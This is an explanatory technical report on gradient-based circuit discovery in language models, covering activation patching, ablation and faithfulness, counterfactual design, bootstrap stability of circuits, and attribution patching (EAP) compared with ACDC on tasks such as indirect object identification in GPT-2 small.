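# Gradient-based circuit discovery in language models and how its circuits hold up on other inputs

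## Circuits, activation patching and the reason for using gradients

Circuit discovery is the search for the small part of a language model's computation that produces a given behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. Researchers call that part a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components, and of the connections between them, that they hold responsible for the behaviour. Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to recover the algorithms inside a neural network from its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input).

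Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand. They changed one part of the model at a time, measured the effect on the output and traced it backwards. This is slow and scales badly. Gradient-based methods are faster. Some estimate the importance of every connection from a few backward passes. A backward pass, which is also used in training, calculates how small changes inside the network would change its output. Other methods train a mask that switches connections off. Both kinds of method find a circuit using a particular collection of prompts, the discovery set, and the circuit may not describe what the model does on other prompts. When it doesn't, the gradient approximation may have misjudged some connections, or the discovery set may have been too narrow to reveal the whole mechanism. The circuit may also be correct for the discovery set, with the model using a different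 mechanism on the new prompts.

### The transformer as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. This vector starts as an embedding of the token and its position, and each layer reads it and adds to it. The additions come from attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and MLP blocks, which are small feed-forward networks that work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

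Components only add to the residual stream, so the input to a component v is the sum of the embedding and the outputs z_u of all earlier components u. Each term in that sum is an edge into v. An edge can run directly from layer 0 to layer 11, even though the running code stores only the total. Component v then normalises the sum and passes it through nonlinear functions, so the effect of changing one edge generally depends on the others.

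GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Together with the embedding and the output, these make 158 nodes, and *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) counts 32,491 edges between them. The count treats each head's query, key and value as three separate inputs. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. Of these edges, 31,320 run into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output.

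The usual graph for GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, but other definitions give different totals. Counting one edge per pair of components would give 11,611. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) includes only the heads and has 28,512 candidate edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts each token position separately and gets about 593,000 for GPT-2 small on one short sentence template. A claim that a circuit contains "1% of the edges" therefore means little unless it says how edges are defined.

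### The running example

The most studied behaviour in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and traced it by hand to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Together these heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the remaining one. "Name mover" heads in the late layers perform the last step by attending to the remaining name and copying it to the output.

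The usual metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. For a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

IOI is an old and narrow task, but researchers still use it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the template varies in controlled ways, and there is earlier work to check against.

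Most experiments also need a counterfactual prompt, which matches the clean prompt except for a change that alters the right answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) replaces the second "John" with a third name, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". No name is repeated now, so the model gives "Mary" and "John" about equal probability and the logit difference falls to roughly zero. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" instead would make "John" the right answer and turn the difference negative.

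### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another run and measures the change in the metric. It takes three forward passes:

1. Run the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run the counterfactual prompt and store every activation.
3. Run one of the two prompts again, but overwrite the chosen activation with its stored value from the other prompt. Everything downstream recomputes as normal.

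The third run can patch in either direction. In a damaging patch ("noising"), the model processes the "John gave" prompt, but the output of one head, for example, is replaced with its output from the "Sally gave" prompt. If the logit difference drops, the head was necessary to maintain the behaviour in that run. In a restoring patch ("denoising"), the model processes the "Sally gave" prompt with the head's clean output inserted. If the logit difference rises towards its clean value, that output was sufficient to restore the behaviour.

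These two tests can find different components. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider this point underrated. Suppose component C needs both A and B. Damaging any of the three breaks the output, so damaging patches find them all. Restoring A or B alone does nothing because the other still carries its counterfactual value, so restoring patches find only C. If C needs just one of A and B, damaging patches find only C, because damaging A or B alone leaves the other working. Restoring patches then find all three, because restoring either A or B brings the answer back.

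The second case occurred when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A researcher using only damaging patches could easily have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Restoring patches can also mislead, because a late component's clean output was computed from clean versions of everything before it. Restoring that output may therefore recover the whole behaviour without showing which earlier components produced it.

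Patching a component changes what every later component receives from it. To test a single edge from u to v, the experimenter replaces z_u with its counterfactual value z′_u only in the sum that forms v's input. Wang and colleagues call their version path patching. It can distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that acts through another head.

### Ablation and faithfulness

Patches to single edges suggest which edges belong in a circuit. Testing the circuit as a whole means keeping its edges and replacing all the others at once, an operation called ablation. The replacement can take several forms:

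- Zero ablation sets the missing contributions to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, though, and later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
- Mean ablation uses the average over a set of prompts, which removes what varies between those prompts and keeps what they share. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, since an average over IOI sentences would still have carried the information that some name occurs twice.
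- Counterfactual ablation uses the values from the matched counterfactual prompt.
- Optimal ablation uses constants that an optimiser has learned, chosen so that inserting them harms the model's performance as little as possible.

Researchers disagree about which type of ablation gives the fairest test. Under counterfactual ablation, component v receives the sum of i_e·z_u + (1 − i_e)·z′_u over its incoming edges, where i_e is 1 if edge e is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. Including every edge gives the clean run, and including none gives the counterfactual run.

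Faithfulness then says how much of the full model's metric the circuit reproduces on its own. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is the metric and the empty circuit is the model with everything ablated. Take a full model with a logit difference of 3.5 and an empty circuit with 0.5. A circuit that reaches 2.9 scores (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8.

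This number can fall below 0 or exceed 1. Wang and colleagues also found "negative" name movers, heads that push the output away from the correct name. A circuit that includes the ordinary name movers but omits the negative ones may reach 4.1, which is a faithfulness of 1.2. A circuit that includes only the negative ones may reach 0.2, which is lower than the empty circuit and gives a faithfulness of −0.1. The ratio also becomes unstable when the full model and the empty circuit have nearly the same metric. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit that handles one type of misleading sentence in a small Pythia model, and 0.20 for a related type. An incomplete circuit can also score near 1, because the effects of omitting a positive head and a negative head can cancel.

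Wang and colleagues calculated the field's best-known faithfulness figure, 87%, by dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. They did not subtract the empty circuit's logit difference, so the 87% is not directly comparable with normalised scores.

### The cost of exact patching

Exact patching needs one forward pass per edge per prompt. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and the 1,000 IOI sentences that Hanna and colleagues generated, that comes to about 32.5 million passes. In a larger model, each pass takes more compute, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

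Whether exact edge-by-edge patching is practical depends on the compute available. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, left it out of their GPT-2 small experiments because it would take too much compute. Hanna and colleagues ran it on the same model and described it as slow. Mueller and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small and the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, with fewer examples than they used for their other methods, but did not run it on models of 2 and 8 billion parameters.

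Gradient methods are meant to replace searches by exact patching such as Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) presented in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts with the full graph and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it replaces the incoming edges one by one with their counterfactual values and measures the KL divergence, which is how far the next-token probabilities have moved from the full model's. If replacing an edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge and tests the remaining edges without it. On the "Greater-Than" task, where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. Conmy and colleagues report that the results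 depended heavily on the threshold, the metric and the counterfactual prompts, and that on IOI the search recovered the negative heads only with very small thresholds.

ACDC automates the manual procedure, but it still runs a new forward pass for every edge it tests. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all edges together from two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt. This takes 3,000 passes for the same 1,000 sentences, but each score is an approximation.

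### Three meanings of "off-distribution"

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that, whatever the search method, patching gives evidence only about the prompts used. This raises the question of how a circuit performs "off-distribution", a term people use in different ways.

It can also mean prompts unlike the discovery set, which is how this report uses it from here on. Such prompts may still be ordinary English. Wang and colleagues split the IOI prompt into two sentences, one about the trip to the store and one about John's gift, and put a third between them, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. With nothing ablated, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name the higher logit 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the original sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Some heads in the circuit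 also attended to the second "Mary", a repetition that was absent from the prompts used in the original analysis.

The term can also mean prompts unlike the model's pretraining data, which is a separate matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) search for circuits on meaningless strings of tokens that the model must copy, and group the tokens by how often they occur in the pretraining text. A string of rare tokens resembles little of the pretraining data, but it is a typical input for a circuit discovered on such strings.

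Finally, ablation can put activations inside the model that no prompt would produce. Zero ablation is the clearest case, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, labels it out-of-distribution by construction. Counterfactual values are safer because each one comes from a real prompt, but they can still create combinations that no prompt would produce. For example, a component can receive some inputs computed for "John gave" and others computed for "Sally gave". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists such incompatibility between a patched value and its new context among the limits of patching. This problem affects every test of a circuit, on familiar prompts as much as on new ones, because a low faithfulness score may result from the ablation damaging the model rather than from anything missing in the circuit.

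## Choosing the prompts, the counterfactuals and the metric

If a component's activation is the same in the clean and counterfactual runs, patching it changes nothing, so the component scores zero no matter how important it is to the model's output. Gradient estimates are also zero in this case, because they multiply the difference between the two activations by a gradient. The choice of prompts therefore determines which parts of the mechanism can appear in the circuit.

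In IOI, for example, replacing the second "John" with "Sally" leaves every activation before that position unchanged, because GPT-2's attention heads can't use later tokens. But the model does part of the task at those earlier positions. At the word after the first "John", a "previous token" head records that "John" came just before, and later heads use this record to detect the repetition. Patching from the "Sally" prompt changes nothing at that word, so it can't show this step. The head may still get some score at the word after "Sally", where its activation does differ, but that score is little evidence of its role in detecting the repetition.

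### Two counterfactuals for IOI

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) used path patching to trace the chain of heads in the IOI circuit backwards from the output. Inhibition heads influence where the name mover heads attend. The inhibition heads get their information from induction heads and duplicate token heads, which respond to the repetition of "John".

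One possible counterfactual swaps the names throughout, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does. The running example becomes "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer becomes "John". The name movers now copy a different name, so patching can detect them. But the second name is still the one that repeats, so a head that only signals "the second name has occurred twice" produces much the same output in both runs and scores near zero.

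Another option is to use unrelated names, as in "When Dan and David went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". This changes the names and removes the repetition, so heads that detect repetition can also receive a score.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared the two counterfactuals on GPT-2 small. They ranked all 144 attention heads by the effects of exact damaging patches and examined the top 26, the number of heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. With unrelated names, an induction head (head 5 in layer 5, or 5.5) ranked second, and all nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads were in the top 26. With swapped names, all four induction heads, including 5.5, fell out of the top 26. Gradient error cannot explain the difference, because the patching was exact. The model's mechanism did not change either, since the clean task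 was the same.

The direction of the patch matters too, and more so with unrelated names. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues used restoring patches instead, eight of those nine heads fell out of the top 26 and head 5.5 dropped to 19th. These heads help only when the heads they feed are also running on the clean prompt. By contrast, restoring name mover 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head, but damaging it lowered the difference by only 0.294, which ranked 12th.

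Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this gap an interaction effect, because it measures how much a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. They prove that it is at most the product of three quantities: how much the head's output changes between the prompts, how much everything that bypasses the head changes, and how sharply the later computation curves. Closely matched prompts keep the first two small, so both directions of patching rank the heads almost alike. The rank correlation between the two directions was 0.92 with swapped names and 0.51 with unrelated names, where 1 is perfect agreement. But swapping names also hides the induction heads, so the higher correlation is not by itself a reason to prefer it.

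The choice of counterfactual also affects which edges are found for multiple-choice questions. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark builds some counterfactuals by relabelling the options from (A)–(D) to (1)–(4). Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Query Circuits* that this mostly finds edges that match labels. They keep the options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", which targets the edges that relate the question to the options.

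### Which prompts to keep

Researchers often discard the prompts that the model gets wrong, since those prompts don't show the behaviour they want to explain. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* applies this filter to IOI. On prompts like the running example, GPT-2 small was right 92.5% of the time and Llama-3-8B 71.7%. The filter therefore removes about one prompt in thirteen for GPT-2 small and more than one in four for Llama. (Wang and colleagues' 99.3% compares only the two names, so a model can pass that test and still rank some other word first.)

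If the prompts are filtered to those the model answers correctly, the circuit describes what happens when the model succeeds. The filter excludes cases in which the mechanism failed or a competing one overrode it, so the circuit may not explain the model's errors. The filter also keeps prompts that the model got right for an unrelated reason.

For some questions it makes more sense to keep only the prompts the model gets wrong. The same paper uses WinoBias, a test of gender bias in which the model must say whom a pronoun refers to. In "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", "she" is the doctor, but Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped answer on 64.8% of such prompts. The researchers kept only those prompts because they wanted to find the components behind the bias. There was no obvious counterfactual, since changing the pronoun and changing the stereotype would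 each isolate a different part of the mechanism. They therefore ablated with averages over 16 prompts that covered every combination of the two.

### What the metric leaves out

The logit difference cancels any change that affects both names' logits equally. A head that made the model expect a name rather than "the" or "him" could therefore score zero even if the counterfactual switched it off completely. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it would register that head, but it would also register changes unrelated to the choice between the names.

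KL divergence from the full model has two other drawbacks. First, it is never negative and rises whether a helpful or a harmful head is damaged, so researchers can't use it to tell the two apart. Second, it is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, so its gradient there is also zero. A method that relied on that gradient alone would score every edge zero.

How much the choice of metric matters seems to depend on the counterfactual. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) lists the IOI heads in GPT-2 small whose effects lay at least two standard deviations from the mean. When the counterfactual replaced tokens with similar ones, logit difference and KL divergence gave the same seven heads, five helpful and two harmful. When it added random noise instead, logit difference gave six helpful heads, and KL divergence gave only three of them, missing name mover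 9.9. These results cover one model and one task, but they are some reason to prefer logit difference when the task has one clear wrong answer to compare with.

### Scores that cancel

Most methods score an edge on each prompt and take the mean. Suppose an edge adds 0.4 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 0.4 on the rest. Its mean score is zero, so it drops out of the circuit even though it matters on every prompt. Averaging the absolute values would keep it, but would also credit edges whose scores are mostly noise and would not distinguish edges that help the model from edges that hurt it.

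Even an edge's mean score over a whole dataset can change sign. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) computed edge scores on ten samples of the data with EAP-IG, a method that averages the gradient over several points between the counterfactual and the clean input. The score was positive in some samples and negative in others for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. They counted only edges whose mean score was more than a millionth away from zero, but that threshold is low, so many of the unstable edges may have been very weak.

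Their remedy is a bootstrap filter:

1. From a dataset of N prompts, draw N with replacement, so that some prompts appear twice and others not at all.
2. Score every edge on this new dataset.
3. Repeat τ times. Nikankin and colleagues used τ = 10.
4. For each edge, calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its τ scores, and form the interval μ ± z·σ/√τ, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.
5. Keep the edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold, on the side that matches the sign of μ.

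The spread across bootstrap samples already estimates the uncertainty in the score, so dividing it by √10 makes the 95% interval about three times too narrow. More repetitions would narrow it further, even with no new prompts.

On validation data, the filter raised average faithfulness across circuit sizes in all six combinations of model and task. But Nikankin and colleagues also measured how closely the circuits matched the full model, counting faithfulness above 1 as an error too. On that measure, the filter made the circuits worse in four of the six combinations. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, the distance from the full model rose from 0.025 to 0.285. The filter apparently removed some useful edges.

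### Keeping token positions apart

Scores can also cancel within a single prompt, because most methods add up an edge's scores over all token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* tested this on IOI in GPT-2 small by ranking the edges twice, once with absolute scores and once with scores that could cancel across positions. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their members, compared with 3.9% for lists made by applying a single rule to different subsets of the data. Adding up scores over positions also favours edges with a small effect at many positions over edges with a large effect at one.

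The position-aware method scores a separate copy of each component at each position. It also needs edges between positions to track the information that attention heads move. To score one of these edges, it replaces a single query, key or value vector with its counterfactual value, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change in that output by the gradient of the metric.

This works directly only if a given position, such as position 5, plays the same role in every prompt. For prompts of varying length, the paper introduces a dataset schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, despite their different lengths. The method sums the scores within each span, averages them over prompts and builds a circuit over the spans. To test that circuit on a prompt, it maps the spans back to individual tokens.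 On Greater-Than, the position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful.

Either a person or a language model can write the schema. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's schemas led to circuits about as faithful as those from human schemas when the model was also given a mask showing which tokens had large gradients. Without the mask, it put all four digits of the starting year in the Greater-Than task into one span. The human schema separated the century from the last two digits, and only the last two determine which answers are valid.

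Schemas restrict the dataset because the spans must come in the same order in every prompt. The researchers therefore split IOI into two datasets, according to whether the right answer came first or second, and searched for a circuit in each. They also dropped the prompts that a language model could not validly divide into spans, which made up as much as 10% of the data.

### Circuit discovery as statistical estimation

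Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's score as an estimate of its average effect over all the prompts the dataset could have contained. They ask how much the circuit would change with a different sample of prompts. They tested IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb. Their models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

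Méloux and colleagues began with exact patching, which doesn't use gradients. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, so some of the variation is in the effects themselves. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, which they attribute to noise from the approximation. However, EAP scores generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects, and the ratio rose because their means had shrunk proportionally more. The higher ratio may therefore be due as much to underestimated effects as to added variation.

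Next they ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples and compared the resulting circuits. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It averaged 0.56 over all models and tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. The index was 0.79 for fresh prompts of the same kind and 0.80 for rephrased prompts.

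Resampling old prompts does more damage than bringing in new ones, probably because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts in the dataset and so behaves like a smaller dataset. The bootstrap circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts, against 15% for circuits from rephrased prompts. That comparison is unfair, though, because the figure for rephrased prompts leaves out the subject-verb task, which Méloux and colleagues did not rephrase and whose circuits had high error rates in at least one of the models.

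*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for rephrasing, that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model. Both findings could hold if the paraphrases in Méloux and colleagues' study stayed close to the original prompts. The 2026 paper also presents CEAP, a modification of EAP-IG that substantially reduces the variation from resampling. This suggests that at least part of the instability comes from the estimator rather than the model.

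Settings that a paper might mention only in passing can affect the circuit even more than the sample does. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations on the instruction-tuned Llama. On Greater-Than, six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts. Yet two of these six, with 10 and 28 edges, had only three edges in common. Their configurations differed in the ablation value (counterfactual or mean) and in how they combined scores across prompts (median or sum). On IOI, a circuit of nine edges and one of six shared a single edge, but this is weaker evidence because every IOI circuit in that comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

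The circuits also changed with the strength of the counterfactual. Méloux and colleagues made counterfactuals by adding random noise to the token embeddings of GPT-2 small, and the overlap between the resulting circuits varied most at a noise amplitude of about 0.2.

They recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and repeat the search with different settings and counterfactual strengths. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which is well above their own average. The index counts every edge equally, so a circuit could fail this test and still have a stable core of important edges.

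### A circuit for one prompt

If an edge's effect varies so much between prompts, one option is to look for a circuit for a single prompt instead of averaging over many. Wu and Barez call this a "query circuit", and it is harder to find than an average circuit. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, circuits that EAP-IG found from single IOI prompts recovered on average less than 50% of the model's performance on those prompts, while a circuit from averaged scores recovered about 65% over the whole dataset. Wu and Barez attribute the single-prompt circuits' lower performance to noisy gradients and to edge scores that don't account for how edges work in combination. Averaging lowers the score of an edge that scores highly on one prompt by chance.

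Their solution is to make several attempts. They produce nine paraphrases of the prompt, score the edges separately on each version, build ten circuits and keep the one that best matches the full model on the original prompt. (For IOI, the "paraphrases" are simply other prompts from the dataset.) They measure the match as

1 − min(|1 − f|, 1)

where f is ordinary faithfulness. Overshooting the full model therefore costs as much as falling short, and the score stays between 0 and 1.

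On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) scored about 0.6 on average. Circuits from the original prompt alone needed about 200,000 edges, more than half the total, to do as well. Wu and Barez choose the best circuit using the same prompt on which they report its score, which inflates the result. But selection alone doesn't account for the 0.6, because on the astronomy questions the best of ten random circuits scored near 0.2 at sizes up to about 50,000 edges.

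Single-prompt circuits overlap only partly with the average circuit. On IOI, the Jaccard index between them was about 0.3, and 30–50% of the edges in a single-prompt circuit also appeared in the average one. Wu and Barez also took one random prompt and five paraphrases of it, and compared the six resulting circuits with the average circuit, using 500 edges for each. All seven circuits shared 66 edges. This suggests a shared core, but the remaining edges could reflect either real differences between prompts or noise in the scores. Either way, an average circuit is a poor guide to the exact path the computation takes on any one prompt.

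### What to record before scoring

A researcher who settles these matters after seeing the circuits can pick whichever combination gives the neatest result. A careful one writes them down first:

- the templates, the number of prompts, and which prompts to hold back for testing (*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* uses 500 for discovery and another 500 for testing)
- the tokens that the counterfactual changes, and the parts of the task that it leaves the same and therefore hides
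- any filter on the model's answers, and the share of prompts it removes
- the metric, and whether the patches damage the clean run or restore the counterfactual one
- the rule for combining scores across prompts and positions, including whether opposite signs can cancel
- the number of bootstrap samples, and how much overlap between their circuits will count as stable
- whether the eventual claim concerns the average over a set of prompts or the model's answer to one of them

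## Scoring every edge with one gradient

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch without running it. A backward pass gives the slope of the metric with respect to each activation, and multiplying that slope by the change the patch would make to the activation gives the estimate. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of work he did at Anthropic in February and March 2022. Later papers date the write-up to 2022 or 2023. The underlying approximation is older, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, also credit two papers from 2016 and 2017.

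### Replacing a patch with a slope

Let a be one activation, such as the output of an attention head, and let M(a) be the metric as a function of that activation. A patch adds d to a, where d is the difference between the activation's values in the two runs. The true effect of the patch is M(a + d) − M(a), which a Taylor expansion writes as a series:

M(a + d) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · d + ½ dᵀHd + …

The gradient ∇M(a) holds one slope for each number in a. The dot product multiplies each slope by the change in that number and adds up the results. H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the slopes themselves change as a moves. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

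M(a + d) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · d

The prompt, the weights and all activations that don't depend on *a* stay fixed. The estimate includes how components downstream of *a* respond to the patch, because the gradient includes their slopes, but it treats each component as linear.

The gradient comes from the run that receives the patch. A damaging patch goes into the clean run, and d is the counterfactual value minus the clean one. A restoring patch goes into the counterfactual run, and d has the opposite sign. Nanda derived the method for restoring patches and noted that it works equally well for damaging ones, which Syed et al. and Kramár et al. use. If the model were linear, the gradients would be the same in both runs and the two estimates would differ only in sign.

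### An example with one ReLU

The two estimates can differ a great deal when the model isn't linear. Suppose the metric depends on a single number x:

M(x) = 2 × ReLU(x − 0.6)

ReLU is a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let x be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run, so the metric falls from 0.8 to 0.

| Patch | Slope | Change in x | Estimated effect | True effect |
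| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damaging (start at x = 1) | 2 | −1 | −2 | −0.8 |
| Restoring (start at x = 0) | 0 | +1 | 0 | +0.8 |

As x falls from 1 to 0, the metric drops with a slope of 2 until x reaches 0.6, then stays at zero. The damaging estimate applies the slope of 2 to the whole distance, so it is 2.5 times the true drop. The restoring estimate starts at x = 0, where the slope is zero, so it estimates no effect.

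In a search for circuits, wrongly scoring a component zero is a worse error than overestimating it. A researcher can check an overestimated component with an exact patch and discard it, but is unlikely to check one that scored zero. Nanda similarly regards attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, for which false negatives matter much more than false positives.

Damaging patches can have this error too. If x were 0 in the clean run and 1 in the counterfactual run, the damaging estimate would be the one at zero. Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives of this kind in Pythia-12B, especially among attention queries and keys. An attention weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in the query or key, although a full patch may change it a lot. Integrated gradients, which the next section explains, reduce the error by averaging the slope over several points between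 the two runs.

### From activations to edges

Let x_v be the sum that forms v's input. Adding some amount to z_u on the edge from u to v adds exactly the same amount to x_v, so the slope of the metric with respect to the edge is the same as its slope with respect to x_v. The score for a damaging patch is therefore

score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∂M/∂x_v

An edge's score is the sender's change in output times the gradient at the receiver's input. Edge attribution patching (EAP), named by Syed and colleagues, scores every edge this way and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

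All edges out of u share the difference z′_u − z_u, and all edges into v share the same gradient. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 receiving inputs, counting three for each head. At each token position, 157 differences and 445 gradients are therefore enough to score all 32,491 edges using only dot products.

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, supply the differences. One backward pass from the metric calculates the gradient at every component's input. The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of edges.

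The gradient at x_v must include only the effect that x_v has on the metric through v. The same residual stream also feeds other components, so its ordinary gradient would mix their effects with v's. Nanda suggests imagining a separate copy of the residual stream that feeds only v, and taking the gradient with respect to that copy.

Normalisation is a further complication because v rescales its whole input vector to a standard size before using it, so changing one edge slightly changes the scale of all the others. Nanda treats the scale as a constant in his edge calculations, which is reasonable when an edge contributes a small part of the residual stream but bad when it contributes most of it. On IOI in GPT-2 small, he found that attribution patching gave good estimates for the outputs, queries, keys and values of heads, but poor ones for the entire residual stream and the first MLP block.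 Patching a single edge usually makes only a small change, which favours EAP, but edges from the embedding or the first MLP block may be exceptions.

### The algorithm

For damaging patches, EAP goes as follows:

1. Pair each clean prompt with a counterfactual of the same length in tokens. Choose a metric whose gradient on the clean run isn't zero, which rules out KL divergence from the full model.
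2. Run the counterfactual prompt and cache the output z′_u of every component at every token position.
3. Run the clean prompt, cache the outputs z_u and calculate the metric.
4. Run one backward pass from the metric and cache the gradient at every component's input.
5. For each edge, subtract z_u from z′_u, take the dot product with the gradient at v's input, and add up the results over token positions.
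6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every pair of prompts and average each edge's scores. Syed and colleagues average the absolute values.
7. Sort the edges from the largest score to the smallest.

For restoring patches, the backward pass runs on the counterfactual prompt instead, and the subtraction in step 5 is reversed.

EAP saves more computation over exact patching as the graph gets larger. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts over 79,000 edges in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, over 720,000 in the 9-billion-parameter version and over 1.5 million in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. Llama has more edges than the larger Gemma because the count depends on the numbers of heads and layers, not parameters. EAP takes three passes per pair of prompts in all three models.

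Nanda calculates how much compute this saves on GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2 small and has 1,200 heads. Exact patching of every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, a 30,000-fold reduction. He admits the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch whole layers or whole heads and split up only the ones that mattered.

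### The early test against ACDC

Syed and colleagues first presented EAP at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023, and their comparison with ACDC is now mainly of historical interest. They tested both methods on three tasks for which other researchers had already found circuits by hand: IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, and Docstring, in which a four-layer transformer with no MLP blocks predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

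They treated the hand-found circuits as the right answer. For each possible circuit size, they calculated the share of hand-found edges that the method recovered and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it measures how well the method separates the two groups of edges. Perfect separation gives an area of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

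EAP had the largest area under the curve on IOI and Greater-Than, but ACDC with KL divergence did better on Docstring. EAP had a larger average area than ACDC over the three tasks, and it used far less compute.

The IOI scores also seemed consistent with the hand-found circuit. Their standard deviation was 0.14 for edges in that circuit and 0.008 for all other edges, only six of which scored beyond ±0.25. On average, edges from name movers had negative scores, because damaging them lowers the logit difference, while edges from negative name movers had positive scores.

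EAP did well even though its estimates were inaccurate. On Docstring, Syed and colleagues compared the scores with exact patching and found an R² of 0.27, so the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects. The Docstring model has no MLP blocks, so the error must have come from attention, normalisation or other nonlinear steps.

The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, which they took as a sign that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two, but the slope alone doesn't show this. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, so the estimated and true effects must have had nearly the same standard deviation. The low slope therefore comes mostly from scatter, with some edges scoring much too high and others much too low.

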